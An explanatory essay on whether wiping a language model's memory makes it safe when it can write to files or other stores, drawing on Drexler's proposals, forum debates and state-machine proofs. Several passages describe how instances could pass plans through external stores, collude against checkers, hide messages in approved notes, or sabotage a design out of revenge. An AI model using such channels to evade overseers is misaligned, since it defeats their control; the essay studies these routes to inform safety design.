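# Does wiping an AI model's memory make it safe if it can write to its environment?

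## What it means for a model to keep nothing between calls

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use these models to build chat assistants and, increasingly, agents, which work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files as they go. Handling a request doesn't change the model, and the model stores nothing about the requests it has handled. Some arguments for the safety of AI systems rest on that fact. But the products do carry information from one message to the next, and often from one week to the next, so something other than the model must store it.

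In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts well how a text continues. The developer then freezes the weights. In use, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the output is complete. In a single request, or call, the model receives text, returns text, and then stops computing.

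Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p to an answer a. Spelling out what this leaves implicit gives

a = f(w, p, r)

where w stands for the weights and r for the luck of the sampling. The same prompt can produce different answers, because r differs each time. But no term on the right refers to an earlier call. That is the sense in which a model is stateless: its output depends only on its fixed weights, the current input and random sampling.

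### One chat message

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example of a short chat. The first request contains "Hello, Claude", which comes to 12 tokens of input, and the model returns "Hello!". The user then asks for a description of language models. The developer's software sends the greeting, the model's reply and the new question together, a total of 30 input tokens, so the model receives its own "Hello!" as part of the input.

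A chat product seems to remember because its software resends the transcript with every message, though the user sees only the new message being sent. A session is a series of calls that share one growing transcript. When the user opens a new chat, the software starts a new transcript and stops sending the old one, so the model's input no longer includes the earlier conversation.

According to the same guide, a developer can write the earlier replies in a transcript instead of using the model's. An invented reply enters the next call just as a genuine one would, and the model has no record of its own to check it against.

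Anthropic also offers a variant, still in beta, in which its servers keep the conversation and the developer sends only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Until then, Anthropic holds the transcript instead of the developer, but it is still stored outside the model.

Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account in a single call, and the transcript of a long enough conversation will fill it.

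### One agent task

An agent makes the same kind of call, but many more of them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a task through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tools and saves its files. Before the model receives anything, the harness assembles general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user's files, and the name of the current folder. It then adds the user's request at the end and makes the first call.

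The model's first output is a tool request, in this case a command that prints the contents of README.md. The model can only write the command, so the harness runs it, appends the request and the file's contents to the transcript, and calls the model again. The second input therefore begins with the whole of the first. This loop may repeat hundreds of times for a single request, until the model's output contains no tool request, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the harness sends everything again with the complaint added.

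By this point the task has produced two kinds of output, the closing message and the edited file. The file is usually the main purpose of using a coding agent, and it stays on the user's disk after the last call ends.

Sending everything again with each call is wasteful because the total amount of data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's interface has an option to reduce this by keeping earlier responses on the server. Bolin explains that Codex leaves it off mainly to keep requests "fully stateless" and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data.

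Codex does use two other methods to reduce work, prompt caching and compaction. With prompt caching, the server saves the computation it has already done on the opening of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. The saved computation persists between calls, but it gives the model no new information, because the harness sends that text anyway. Compaction goes further: when the transcript grows too long, the harness replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model, which users could read. Now it is a list that includes an encrypted item, which users can't read and which Bolin describes as preserving "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation".

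The harness determines what remains when a session ends. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which documents the company's coding agent, states that each new session begins with a fresh context window, but that the program saves every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, from which the user can later resume the session. So a harness that "discards" a transcript has stopped including it in the model's input, but copies may well exist.

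### The model, the system, and three places for information

Van Duijn and colleagues put the structure of an agent in one line: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. What is true of the first term may be false of the sum. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives an example about ability. GeneGPT, a language model connected to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not", Lin comments. (That range covers several models, so the tools may not explain the whole gap, but the point stands.)

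The fourth misconception Lin describes is a pair of opposite beliefs. One is that language models learn from a user's chats and remember the user. The other is that they are stateless and remember nothing. Lin rejects both because neither distinguishes between three places where information can be stored. The weights hold a compressed, lossy record of the training data. The context holds whatever the current input contains. Outside the model, the surrounding software picks material from logs, user profiles, documents and databases to put into later prompts.

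| Place | What changes it | What a new session does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training | Nothing |
| Context | Every call | Empties it; the harness then refills it with standing instructions and anything it loads from outside |
| Outside stores | Users, the harness, other programs, and the model's own output where its tools allow | Nothing |

The belief that a model remembers and the belief that it is stateless are each true of part of a product. Ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged, and Lin accepts the word "stateless" only in that sense. A product that keeps a file of user preferences brings them back next week. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about the whole product from a fact about one part. People who think the model remembers put too much trust in what looks like learning, and Lin warns that those who think it is stateless design systems on the assumption of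 zero state. Lin would replace the question of whether the model remembers with the more practical question of where the product stores information and how it reuses it.

Even the weights are fixed only for a time. Lin notes that developers may train later models on the logs of a deployed product, so what users and models write this year can eventually affect the weights of a later model.

The phrase "erasing the model's memory" is therefore imprecise. Erasing removes the context but leaves the weights unchanged, and the model has nothing else of its own to erase. It also leaves the stores, which are places outside the model that hold information after a call ends, such as files, code repositories or web pages. A writable environment is a deployment in which the model's outputs can change a store, as in the Codex task above. Read-back occurs when stored information returns to the input of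 a later call. Without read-back, a store has no effect on the model.

### Models that carry a numerical state

The description of a model as text in and text out omits the numerical representations of earlier tokens, which the server keeps in what engineers call the KV cache. A standard model uses all of them to produce each new token, so the cache grows with the length of the text. To save space, some newer designs replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super as large released models of this hybrid type.

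Each entry in the KV cache belongs to one position in the text, whereas each entry in the recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens, so no one can remove a given fact by finding and deleting a single number. If the server carries the state into a later request, deleting a sentence from the visible prompt does not remove its influence on the state.

Fu and colleagues tested whether this influence matters. They built pairs of conversations with identical public text but different private rules for how the model should respond. Just before the next question, they moved the recurrent state of one conversation into the other and left the attention cache in place. This shifted the model's preference between the two rules' answers. They could also still infer private facts from the state after the conversation had moved on to public matters.

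For a model of this type, the equation can therefore include a fourth term, giving a = f(w, p, r, s), where s is the state the server passes in. The server can carry this state over between calls or start each call with a fresh one, which makes the model stateless again. The experiments ran on the researchers' own workloads, so they are not evidence that any commercial provider carries recurrent state between a user's separate sessions. They do mean that whether a model is stateless can depend on a setting in the serving software, and that the text of a prompt may not be a complete record of what an answer depended on.

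*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), sorts memory by form into text-like (or "token-level"), parametric and latent, while Lin sorts it by place. A retained recurrent state is latent in the survey's scheme and a store in Lin's, though one that nobody can read.

### What engineers mean by "stateless"

Software engineers had used the word "stateless" for decades before language models. *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, the dissertation chapter in which Roy Fielding set out the design principles behind the web, requires each request to a server to contain everything the server needs to understand it. The server can't use stored context, so the client keeps the session's state. According to Fielding, this lets a monitoring system understand a request without looking beyond it, makes recovery from partial failures easier, and lets the server free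 its resources quickly. The drawback is that requests repeat data, as Codex's do when it sends its transcript again and again.

Later guides for web applications turned this into a rule about where to store data. The Twelve-Factor App's *VI. Processes* prescribes processes that are "stateless and share-nothing" and requires all data that must persist to be stored in a "stateful backing service", typically a database. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, applies the rule to an online shop. The shop's program keeps no record of a customer's cart, but the shop still keeps one in a database, so the customer finds the same items on a phone or a laptop.

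People who meet the idea for the first time tend to object that every application needs some state. The answer in O'Reilly's *Stateless processes in cloud native apps* is that state may exist as long as the application does not keep it. A database without state, the article adds, would make no sense. So the engineering term describes one component and implies that another component does the remembering. The state has moved; it has not gone away. (The article also warns engineers not to count on files, because disks in the cloud can vanish. For a coding agent on someone's laptop the files are the very thing that lasts.)

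AI companies now build agents this way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted agent service, in which both the model and the harness are stateless. A log outside both of them, which Anthropic calls the session, records every event and lasts much longer than any one context window. If the harness crashes, the service starts another, which fetches the log and continues from the last event.

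Engineers value statelessness because it lets them kill any copy of a program at any moment without stopping the job. People who cite a model's statelessness as a safety property hope for nearly the opposite, that erasing the model's memory also ends whatever was under way. The engineers assume that something outside the model keeps a record of the work, while the others assume that nothing does. This leaves open what erasing the model's memory assures when a record of the work is kept elsewhere.

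## The safety claims that rest on erasing memory

The idea that forgetting could make an AI system safer predates today's chatbots. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer Eric Drexler worked out an early version for a deliberately hard case. He assumed that AI systems can already build better AI systems quickly, that nobody understands their inner workings, that commercial pressure guarantees their use, and that nobody knows how to control an agent far more capable than people. He asked how people could still get useful answers from such systems without creating an agent that pursues long-range plans of its own.

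In 2023, commenters on internet forums applied similar reasoning to language models and drew stronger conclusions. Both are versions of the statelessness argument, the claim that erasing a model's memory between calls or sessions makes the system safer.

### What Drexler proposed

The 2015 report combines five controls. In the first, distillation, an AI system builds the smallest system that can still learn well. Distillation would strip out vocabulary and historical facts, which are bulky and can be learned later if needed. People then control what knowledge they give the small system, train narrow specialists, and combine the specialists into larger systems. To control memory, engineers save a copy of the trained system, called a checkpoint, and start each new task from that copy.

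Starting every task from the checkpoint stops the system from accumulating information across tasks. A thousand aircraft design problems may reveal a good deal about the outside world even if each reveals only a little, but the system working on the thousandth has seen none of the others. Drexler adds that resetting also has an ordinary engineering benefit, because a system that starts every task in the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

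But a design system that never builds on its earlier work would be a poor one, and the report's worked example restores some memory. Some programs generate engineering designs and others evaluate them. A "curator" selects designs that are new and perform well and stores them in a catalogue, which the generating programs can consult on later tasks. Drexler calls this an "effective and yet narrowly domain-specific form of cumulative learning". So the 2015 version already stores some of the system's own output and makes it available to the system later. The curator limits which designs are stored, and a compact standard format can reduce how much information each one carries.

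Drexler wrote that the techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because people could assemble specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. His report lists internet access among the risks that need more study.

Four years later, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, based the case for safety on the task instead. The report describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Part of it responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources, since both are useful for many purposes. Drexler points out that this argument applies only if the final goal concerns the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating a given sentence,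 and more intelligence would not give it one. Effort spent on long-range subgoals would only waste resources, so developers who select for speed and low cost would tend to select against it.

Here the limit comes from what developers train a system to do and what they penalize it for. Memory has little to do with it, since a system's task could be bounded or unbounded whether or not the system has a memory.

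Memory is secondary to the main argument in the 2019 report. Drexler imagines a brilliant expert who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. We would still recognize the expert's intelligence, so competence does not require continued learning. Each released version of an AI system can likewise be "a fixed, stable software object".

Forgetting matters more in the discussion of collusion, where several superintelligent systems that people use to check one another's answers might cooperate to deceive them instead. Drexler argues that people can make this difficult by using many systems with different histories and aims, and by arranging "single-move decision processes in which most actions are unobservable". Single-move decisions are a by-product of running "fixed (hence memory-free)" copies on many problems, which is natural to do anyway. But erasing the systems'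 memories does not determine whether they can observe one another's actions, because that depends on their surroundings.

Drexler did consider the surroundings. In another passage, he imagines a system driven by reinforcement learning (training by reward) with "read/write access to the internet" and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

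A 2023 forum summary credits Drexler with a plan to divide every assignment into the smallest, shortest possible subtasks and erase the system's memory after each one, or whenever a time limit expires. According to the summary, this fixes most alignment problems, meaning problems of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This is simpler and much stronger than what Drexler wrote. In the 2015 report, a fresh start for each task is one option, presented alongside a relaxed alternative, and in 2019 the bounds come mostly from the nature of the task.

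Drexler's later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, also relied more on structure than on forgetting. It describes an arrangement in which some models produce diverse proposals, others criticize them, and others carry out what people choose. One contrast it draws is between agents with open-ended goals and agencies whose bounded tasks have time and budget limits. A reader objected that a developer could put the same limits on a single agent. If so, the safety benefit comes from the limits, which don't require dividing the system into parts or erasing its memory.

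### The forum version

Gerald Monroe, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the bolder claim in a 2023 debate about whether to pause AI development. He opposed a pause and wanted people to build powerful AI as fast as feasible, so safety had to come entirely from the design. His design divides a large job into subtasks, validates each one, and hands them to "thousands of temporary instances". It also filters the information that reaches the instances making important decisions.

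The argument in that debate extends beyond short tasks. Developers freeze the weights, so the model in use is exactly the one they tested, and they start each task with a fresh prompt. According to the argument, an AI system can automate most jobs without a running inner monologue, a continuous existence, learning on the job or long-term goals. People assume it needs these because they picture a very clever person.

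These proposals are modeled on the stateless microservice, a small program that does one job for other programs. An advocate in another thread described a system whose weights never change while it is in use, and in which each piece of work is a "transaction" that returns the software to its starting state and erases all intermediate values. For example, a bricklaying robot might have its state cleared after it finishes each wall.

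The motive was reliability as much as safety. The argument in the pause debate was that accumulated state causes most software failures. Its examples were the Patriot missile and the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. The Patriot example fits well because the timing error grew the longer the software ran, so restarting the system would have helped.

Monroe thought the approach would scale to designing an airliner. Before giving a model the real assignment, developers could give it thousands of similar ones and check the results for sabotage. The model would be unable to tell which assignment was real and would have "no memory of any of the prior steps". Monroe argued that it also could not collaborate with future versions of itself, because it would not know who would check the product, and developers would scrap a model they caught.

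### Five claims

Erasing a model's memory is supposed to have several safety benefits. These depend on different assumptions, so erasure may provide one without providing the others.

**Claim 1: a model that forgets cannot pursue long projects or care about later outcomes.** The argument about long projects is that they take many calls, and each call after the first needs a record of what has been done and what comes next. Only the model's memory could hold that record, so erasing the memory destroys it. The second half of the claim is about the system's horizon, meaning how far into the future its choices are selected to influence outcomes. It also assumes that a system can aim only at outcomes it will still be there to register. One advocate argued that power-seeking comes from a running tally, such as money earned, and that the motive disappears if another instance will have taken over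 by the time the tally rises. Drexler's route to a short horizon instead requires training that rewards only the result of the task at hand, and it would work just as well for a system that remembered everything.

**Claim 2: behaviour measured in tests carries over to deployment.** This requires that the weights stay the same, that the inputs in use resemble the inputs in testing, that the model cannot tell the two apart, and that the testers notice sabotage when it happens. Then statistics can do the rest. If the model sabotages a task with probability p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is

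(1 − p)ⁿ

and after n clean tests the testers can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n. Three thousand clean airliner designs would put it below about one in a thousand. The formula treats the tests as independent, and forgetting helps to justify that: if nothing passes from one task to the next, the order of the tasks makes no difference.

Monroe would add a detector that measures how closely the current task resembles the training data, to keep the inputs familiar. In the pause debate, Monroe also argued for combining several checks. If a model breaks a rule 10% of the time and a second stage misses 20% of those violations, violations get through 2% of the time, and further stages can lower that figure. Monroe's opponent, who favoured a moratorium on unsafe systems, replied that this works if developers can specify which outputs to forbid and have a complete list of threats. The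 opponent thought developers could not define in advance the outputs they wanted from a system meant to do anything at all.

**Claim 3: a reset returns the system to a known condition.** This claim has to specify which part of the system is reset. It assumes that engineers have a saved copy of that part, that they know how it behaves, that restarting restores it exactly, and that nothing outside it has changed in the meantime. Drexler's 2015 report makes the second assumption explicit by calling for a return to an "early and non-problematic checkpoint", which requires someone to have established that the checkpoint was unproblematic. The microservice version of the claim is stronger, since a transaction is supposed to leave the whole software system as it was.

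**Claim 4 is that instances cannot coordinate or pass on plans.** To coordinate, instances would have to exchange messages, leave records, observe one another's actions, or reach the same plan independently. The claim assumes that they can do none of these.

The last route was controversial from the start because erasing memory cannot close it. The standard objection is that systems much smarter than people could work out what similar systems would do and cooperate without communicating. Drexler replies in a footnote to the 2019 report that such systems would also infer that some of the others were unlike themselves, including judges assigned to expose them, and would conclude that collusion was risky or infeasible. Forum advocates added that developers could include models from separate training runs, which would have less in common.

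**Claim 5: people can read whatever is carried over.** Advocates wanted tasks to be able to build on earlier work, so they allowed a new session to load the text of an old one and a different model to continue the work. They considered this safe because they assumed that only text passes between calls, that it means the same to the model as to a human reader, and that some person or program actually checks it.

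### Early replies

The design was based on a forecast that developers of production systems would avoid accumulated state because it makes software unreliable. One commenter would "buy" about 75% of this forecast, but not 95%, and noted that one of Microsoft's first big restrictions on its Bing chatbot was a limit on conversation length. The commenter's remaining doubt was about personal assistants, which are more useful if they remember their users.

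*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* develops that doubt into an economic case. An agent that has worked out something important should not have to repeat the computation next time, or risk failing to work it out again. People can also teach an agent a task far more easily if it remembers their small corrections. Anthropic's hosted agents have since combined stateless parts, as the forecast predicted, with a lasting log.

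The same commenter also described how a memoryless system could have long-run effects. In the example, a chatbot of roughly human ability remembers no earlier conversations but has been trained to be helpful. Staff at the company that makes it ask it for advice on strategy. In each session it concludes afresh that a better chatbot with more computing power would help more people, and it advises accordingly. After ten years, the company has pushed steadily in that direction. The advocate replied that there was no "it" to have such an agenda, and that the agency lay with the users. The commenter was willing to describe it that way but saw no reason to expect a different outcome. In this scenario the continuity comes from the weights, which are the same in every session, and from the people who act on the advice.

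In a discussion of how to define harm mathematically, a commenter raised a more basic challenge, asking why storing no state would guarantee that a system's outputs obey any meaningful constraint. An advocate replied that nobody can damage an isolated system that never changes, which addressed tampering rather than the system's behaviour. Pressed further, the advocate listed other requirements: filtered inputs, a fixed message format that omits anything the model doesn't need (even the date), a check that each input resembles the training data, and realistic large-scale testing. The advocate said the scheme would fail if any of these was missing, and would probably need ten or more further protections that nobody had yet invented. On this account, forgetting is one of many necessary protections, which is close to Drexler's position in 2015.

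The commenter also worried that a safe low-agency system does nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. The advocate replied that if, for example, a single continuous agent gets ten times as much out of its resources as a network of agents whose memories are erased, the people running the network need at least ten times the resources to stay safe. The advocate guessed that the real advantage was less than twofold but had no measurement of it.

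Another exchange concerned the text that models write as they reason. A researcher interested in systems that think mostly in readable text described them as mostly stateless, while conceding that long stretches of free text might leave room for hidden coordination. An advocate of microservices disagreed with the label: free text *is* accumulated state. Language models of the time were fairly safe all the same, in the advocate's view, because their only state was one buffer that people could read. The danger would come if developers hid memory cells inside the network, where nobody could examine the values. (The recurrent state that Fu and colleagues studied comes close to this description, at least when a server carries it from one request to the next.)

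The advocate also proposed a test in which a different model picks up the stored text and finishes the task. If it does much worse, the first model may have used the space for something other than the task. The test can detect a private code only if the code takes up space the task needed or garbles the text for other readers, so a message hidden in the wording of otherwise good notes would pass.

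### The premise under the first four claims

The commenter who had accepted 75% of the forecast replied with the example of Bing's chatbot, which had no memory of its own and did not learn from its conversations. Users had published accounts of what it had said, including the story of a person who had revealed its internal name, Sydney. A later session could find that story by searching the web and respond to the person with hostility, much as if it had remembered. The commenter called this a kind of external state and thought it much harder to eliminate than internal state.

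The point applies beyond chatbots with a search function. Take two calls on either side of an erasure, and write a₁ for the output of the earlier one and p₂ for the input of the later one. Claims 1 to 4 all assume that p₂ would have been the same whatever a₁ had been. In other words, nothing outside the model carries information from one call to a later one. If something does, a project can keep its record there, and instances can leave plans for one another. Deployment can produce inputs that depend on a long history no test included, and a reset can restore the model while leaving in place the material that will shape its next answer. (Whether this is enough to give the combined system a memory in the full sense takes a proof.)

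Advocates rarely wrote this premise down, perhaps because the word "stateless" seems to imply it. But the premise fails even for the bricklaying robot. Clearing the robot's state leaves the wall standing, and the robot's cameras can see that wall when it starts on the next one.

When the commenter raised the Bing case, the advocate agreed that state would build up in the world and proposed a design meant to be safe anyway. In the advocate's example, a model finds its own past on the web and, seeking revenge, designs a building that will collapse. A second model inspects the blueprint, and a third controls the construction machinery and halts if it finds no safe way to build. Both must run in isolation, with access only to databases that have not changed since the models were created. The design accepts that the first model can recover its past and tries to keep the other two cut off from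 theirs, but they still have to receive the first model's blueprint.

Claim 5 differs from the other four because it assumes that text passes between calls. Anyone who relies on people reading that text cannot defend the first four claims by saying that nothing passes. They would have to show that text a reader had approved could not carry a project, a plan or an untested history.

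## How a memoryless model and a writable store make a system with memory

In 1936, in one of the founding papers of computer science, Alan Turing considered whether a written record can stand in for a memory. In a passage that Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint in *Turing and Post on Computability*, he describes a person who breaks off from a calculation, goes away, forgets all about it, and later comes back and carries on. The person can do this by leaving a "note of instructions" before stopping. In the extreme case, the person does only one step per sitting, and each note explains how to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then completely determine how far the work has got.

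Turing also assumed that the person has a limited number of "states of mind" and can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, much as a model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call. Neither limit seriously restricts what the person can compute, because they can look several times to take in more symbols and write on the paper what they can't keep in mind.

A language model that can write to files is in nearly the same position. Some notation helps show where such a system's memory is and how large it can be.

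### Two parts, one machine

Let the environment be everything outside the model that can affect the model's later inputs, including files, databases, web pages and the people who read its output. Write s for the environment's current condition. A call then has three parts:

x = O(s)

a = f(x)

s′ = T(s, a)

The harness uses a function O to build an input x from the environment. The model f is a fixed map from x to an output, or action, a. T describes how the environment changes in response to a, and the harness builds the next input from the environment's new state s′, so x′ = O(s′).

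The map f has no memory, since the same x leads to the same a on the first call and on the thousandth. But substituting the first two lines into the third gives

s′ = T(s, f(O(s)))

and the right-hand side depends on nothing except s. A system whose present condition determines its next one is a state machine. (A turnstile is a simple one. It is either locked or unlocked, and a coin or a push moves it from one to the other.) So the model and its environment together form a state machine, although f on its own has no state at all.

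This is also memory in the ordinary sense. Suppose a call last week could have written either 0 or 1 to a file, and today's request is the same in both cases. If the harness includes the file in the input, f can respond differently depending on which was written. An observer who sees only requests and responses will conclude that the agent remembers last week.

The argument still holds when other people and programs also change the environment, though T then needs an extra term for outside events. It also holds when the model samples its output, which gives each action a probability, so s determines only the probabilities of the next condition. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines present-day agents with almost the same three parts: a set of states, a function that builds a prompt from the state, and a harness function that turns the old state and the model's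 reply into a new state. Each transition contains exactly one call to the model, and the paper's results hold whether or not the model's replies involve chance.

### Moving a memory outside

A memoryless map can reproduce everything that any controller with M internal states does, if the map can read and rewrite about log₂(M) bits outside itself. A controller is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. When it is in state z and receives observation y, it takes the action g(z, y) and moves to the state h(z, y). The proof takes four steps.

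1. Number the controller's states and write the numbers in binary. This takes log₂(M) bits, rounded up.
2. Put that many bits in a store, set them to the controller's starting state, and include them in every input. The input is now the pair (y, z).
3. Let f be the fixed table that maps each pair (y, z) to two outputs, the action g(z, y) and an instruction to overwrite the bits with h(z, y). No entry in the table refers to an earlier call.
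4. Suppose that, before some call, the store holds the state that the controller would be in. The map then receives the same y and z as the controller, takes the same action, and writes the state that the controller would move to. So the store is also correct before the next call. It was correct before the first, so it is correct before every call, and the two systems never differ.

If the controller makes random choices, f draws the action and the new bits together, with the probabilities that the controller would have used.

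Limiting the store's size is a weak restriction, because the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Ten bits are enough for a controller with 1,000 states, and each additional bit doubles the number of states the store can distinguish. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, can distinguish 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ states.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, prove a version of this for environments that involve chance and are only partly observable to the controller. They make k copies of the environment, one for each memory state, and let the controller see which copy it is in. With each action, the controller also chooses which copy to move to. Memoryless controllers in this enlarged environment produce exactly the same set of random processes as controllers with k memory states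 in the original, so moving the memory into the environment doesn't change what the controller can do. A test of behaviour alone therefore can't reveal whether a system's memory is inside or outside it.

The result from Junges and colleagues depends on when the memory is updated. Some controllers update their memory only after observing the outcome of an action, so a store that changes at the same moment as the action lags behind them. They solve this by adding a step in which the memory can catch up, which for a language-model agent would be one more call.

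A system whose store has too few bits performs measurably worse. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, define a B-bit controller as one with at most 2ᴮ memory states and calculate how much performance it must lose. In one of their examples, an object moves around a ring of K positions, and the controller has to name the object's position at every step. Sometimes a sensor reports the position. Otherwise it reports only how far the object has just moved, which is useless to a controller that doesn't know where the object was. If the sensor makes no errors and 2ᴮ divides K, the best B-bit controller is right on 2ᴮ/K of the steps where the sensor reports only movement. With 16 positions, this fraction is 1/16 with no memory, 1/8 with one bit, 1/4 with two bits and 1/2 with three, and with four bits the controller is always right.

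The current observation doesn't count towards the B bits, and a controller that can see what it needs requires no memory. The bricklaying robot, for instance, can see how much of its wall is built.

### An agent that has to count to three

Suppose an operator runs an agent called "nightly" once a night, each time in a new session. Its task is to archive a record only on the third consecutive night that the record has gone unused. The input contains only the statement that nobody used the record that day, so it is identical every night.

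Without a store, nightly has to follow the same rule each night, because it has nothing to tell one night from another. If the rule involves no chance, nightly archives the record on the first night or never, and fails either way. The alternative is to archive with some probability p each night. Success then requires leaving the record alone twice and archiving it on the third night, which has probability

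(1 − p)² p

This is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/27, or about 15%. A more capable model would do no better, because the input contains no information about which night it is.

Now let nightly read and write two bits.

| Night | Bits in the input | Action | Bits written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | Leave the record | 01 |
| 2 | 01 | Leave the record | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | Archive the record | 11 |
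| 4 and later | 11 | Nothing | 11 |

It succeeds every time. The four rows are a fixed map, with one more rule: if somebody uses the record, the model writes 00 and starts again. The model keeps no memory between calls. On any night the operator could replace it with a fresh copy, or with a different model that follows the same table, and the record would still go to the archive on night three.

One bit gives a result in between. The best strategy for nightly is to leave the record alone while the bit is 0, changing the bit to 1 with probability 2/3 each night, and then to archive the record with probability 2/3 each night once the bit is 1. It succeeds if exactly one of the first two nightly draws triggers an action and the third draw does too. The probability of this is 2 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 8/27, or about 30%.

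The gap widens as the count gets longer. If nightly had to act on the thirtieth night, its best chance without a store would be about 1.2%, while five bits would still make success certain. More generally, Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues note in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (1999) that the best memoryless policy, even one that uses chance, can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. They also point out that a finite memory can hold only a limited number of events, but for any length of time. If nightly's operator paused it for a year after the second night, the bits would still read 10 when it started again.

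### Learning with external memory

The idea of giving a memoryless learner bits to write on dates from the 1990s. In 1999, *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, combined a set of memory bits with a reinforcement learner that responds only to its current input. That input included the bits, and the learner's actions included setting and clearing them. The paper called this approach stigmergic, a term from the study of insects, whose work leaves traces that prompt further work. Its everyday examples are a grocery list and a book left by the door as a reminder to take it to work. In both cases, people change what they will see later so they don't have to remember what to do.

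Peshkin and colleagues' central result is that, with enough memory bits, the best memoryless policy for the inner learner makes the whole system behave optimally.

Their main test problem is a cart that drives along a line to pick up a load and then brings it back. The positions in between look the same in both directions, and the cart can't sense whether it is loaded, so a memoryless driver halfway along can't tell which way to go. One bit solves the problem if the driver sets it at the unloading end and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading end and drives left.

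Peshkin and colleagues tried two learning methods on five small problems, adding one bit in the four that required memory. On a five-position version of the cart problem, most runs found the shortest trip, though some later lost it. They then added a second loading point with a penalty. One method still came close to the best policy, but the other did not. So even when one bit was enough, whether the system learned to use it depended on the training method.

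### A frozen language model as the processor

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected a trained language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an outside memory without changing the model's weights, and showed that the combination can carry out any computation that any computer can.

The proof uses a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one position at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A universal one can imitate any other Turing machine if the right program is on its tape. Schuurmans chose a very small one, with 15 states and two symbols, and wrote a prompt for each state.

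In each cycle, a short program fetches the next prompt from the memory, fills in the symbol from the current tape position and calls the model. The model's reply specifies what to write, which way to move and which prompt comes next. Simple pattern-matching code then makes those changes in the memory. For instance, if the machine is in state A and the symbol is 0, the correct reply writes 0, moves one place to the right and selects the prompt for state B. The model acts as the computer's processor, and the memory holds everything that lasts from one cycle to the next.

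One of the 15 states ignores the symbol, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans switched off random sampling, ran the model on all 29, and got the correct reply each time. Every computation, however long, is a sequence of calls that use only those 29 prompts. The checks therefore cover everything the model will do in this system, but they don't show what the system will compute, because that depends on what is on the tape.

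Without the memory, the model can compute far less. Schuurmans observes that a deterministic language model with a limited input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this equivalence in both directions and shows that a context of two tokens, one for the current state and one for the new symbol, is enough to simulate any such machine.

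*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) raises two objections. The first is that the pattern-matching code between the model and the memory weakens the 2023 result. This matters for judging how much of the computing the model does by itself, but it matters less for safety, because real agents also have a harness that carries out what the model writes. The second is that language models can be universal without outside memory, by generating text that becomes part of their own input. But the state is then in the text of a single run, so discarding that text at the end of a session erases the state.

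Universality also requires unlimited memory, which no real disk provides. *Neural Paging* (2026) proves a similar theorem for agents whose outside memory grows with the length of the input, but it assumes that retrieval from that memory works. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) extends the result to agents that combine several models with simple tools and a memory module. These theorems establish that outside memory does not limit what such a system can compute. A safety argument can fail with far less memory than universality requires, since nightly needs only two bits.

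### What the channel requires

For one call to influence a later one through a store, four conditions have to hold.

1. The earlier call can write, meaning that its output can change the store.
2. The writing lasts until the later call.
3. The later call reads it, because the harness includes it in the input or the model requests it with a tool.
4. The later call acts on it, meaning that its output differs from what it would have been without the writing.

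Each condition is necessary because the first output can influence the later one only through the store and then the later input. Nightly would be back at 15% if its folder were read-only, if the operator wiped the disk every morning, if the harness didn't load the file, or if the model ignored the two bits. An operator can break the connection by removing any one of the four conditions, but has to do so for every store the agent can reach.

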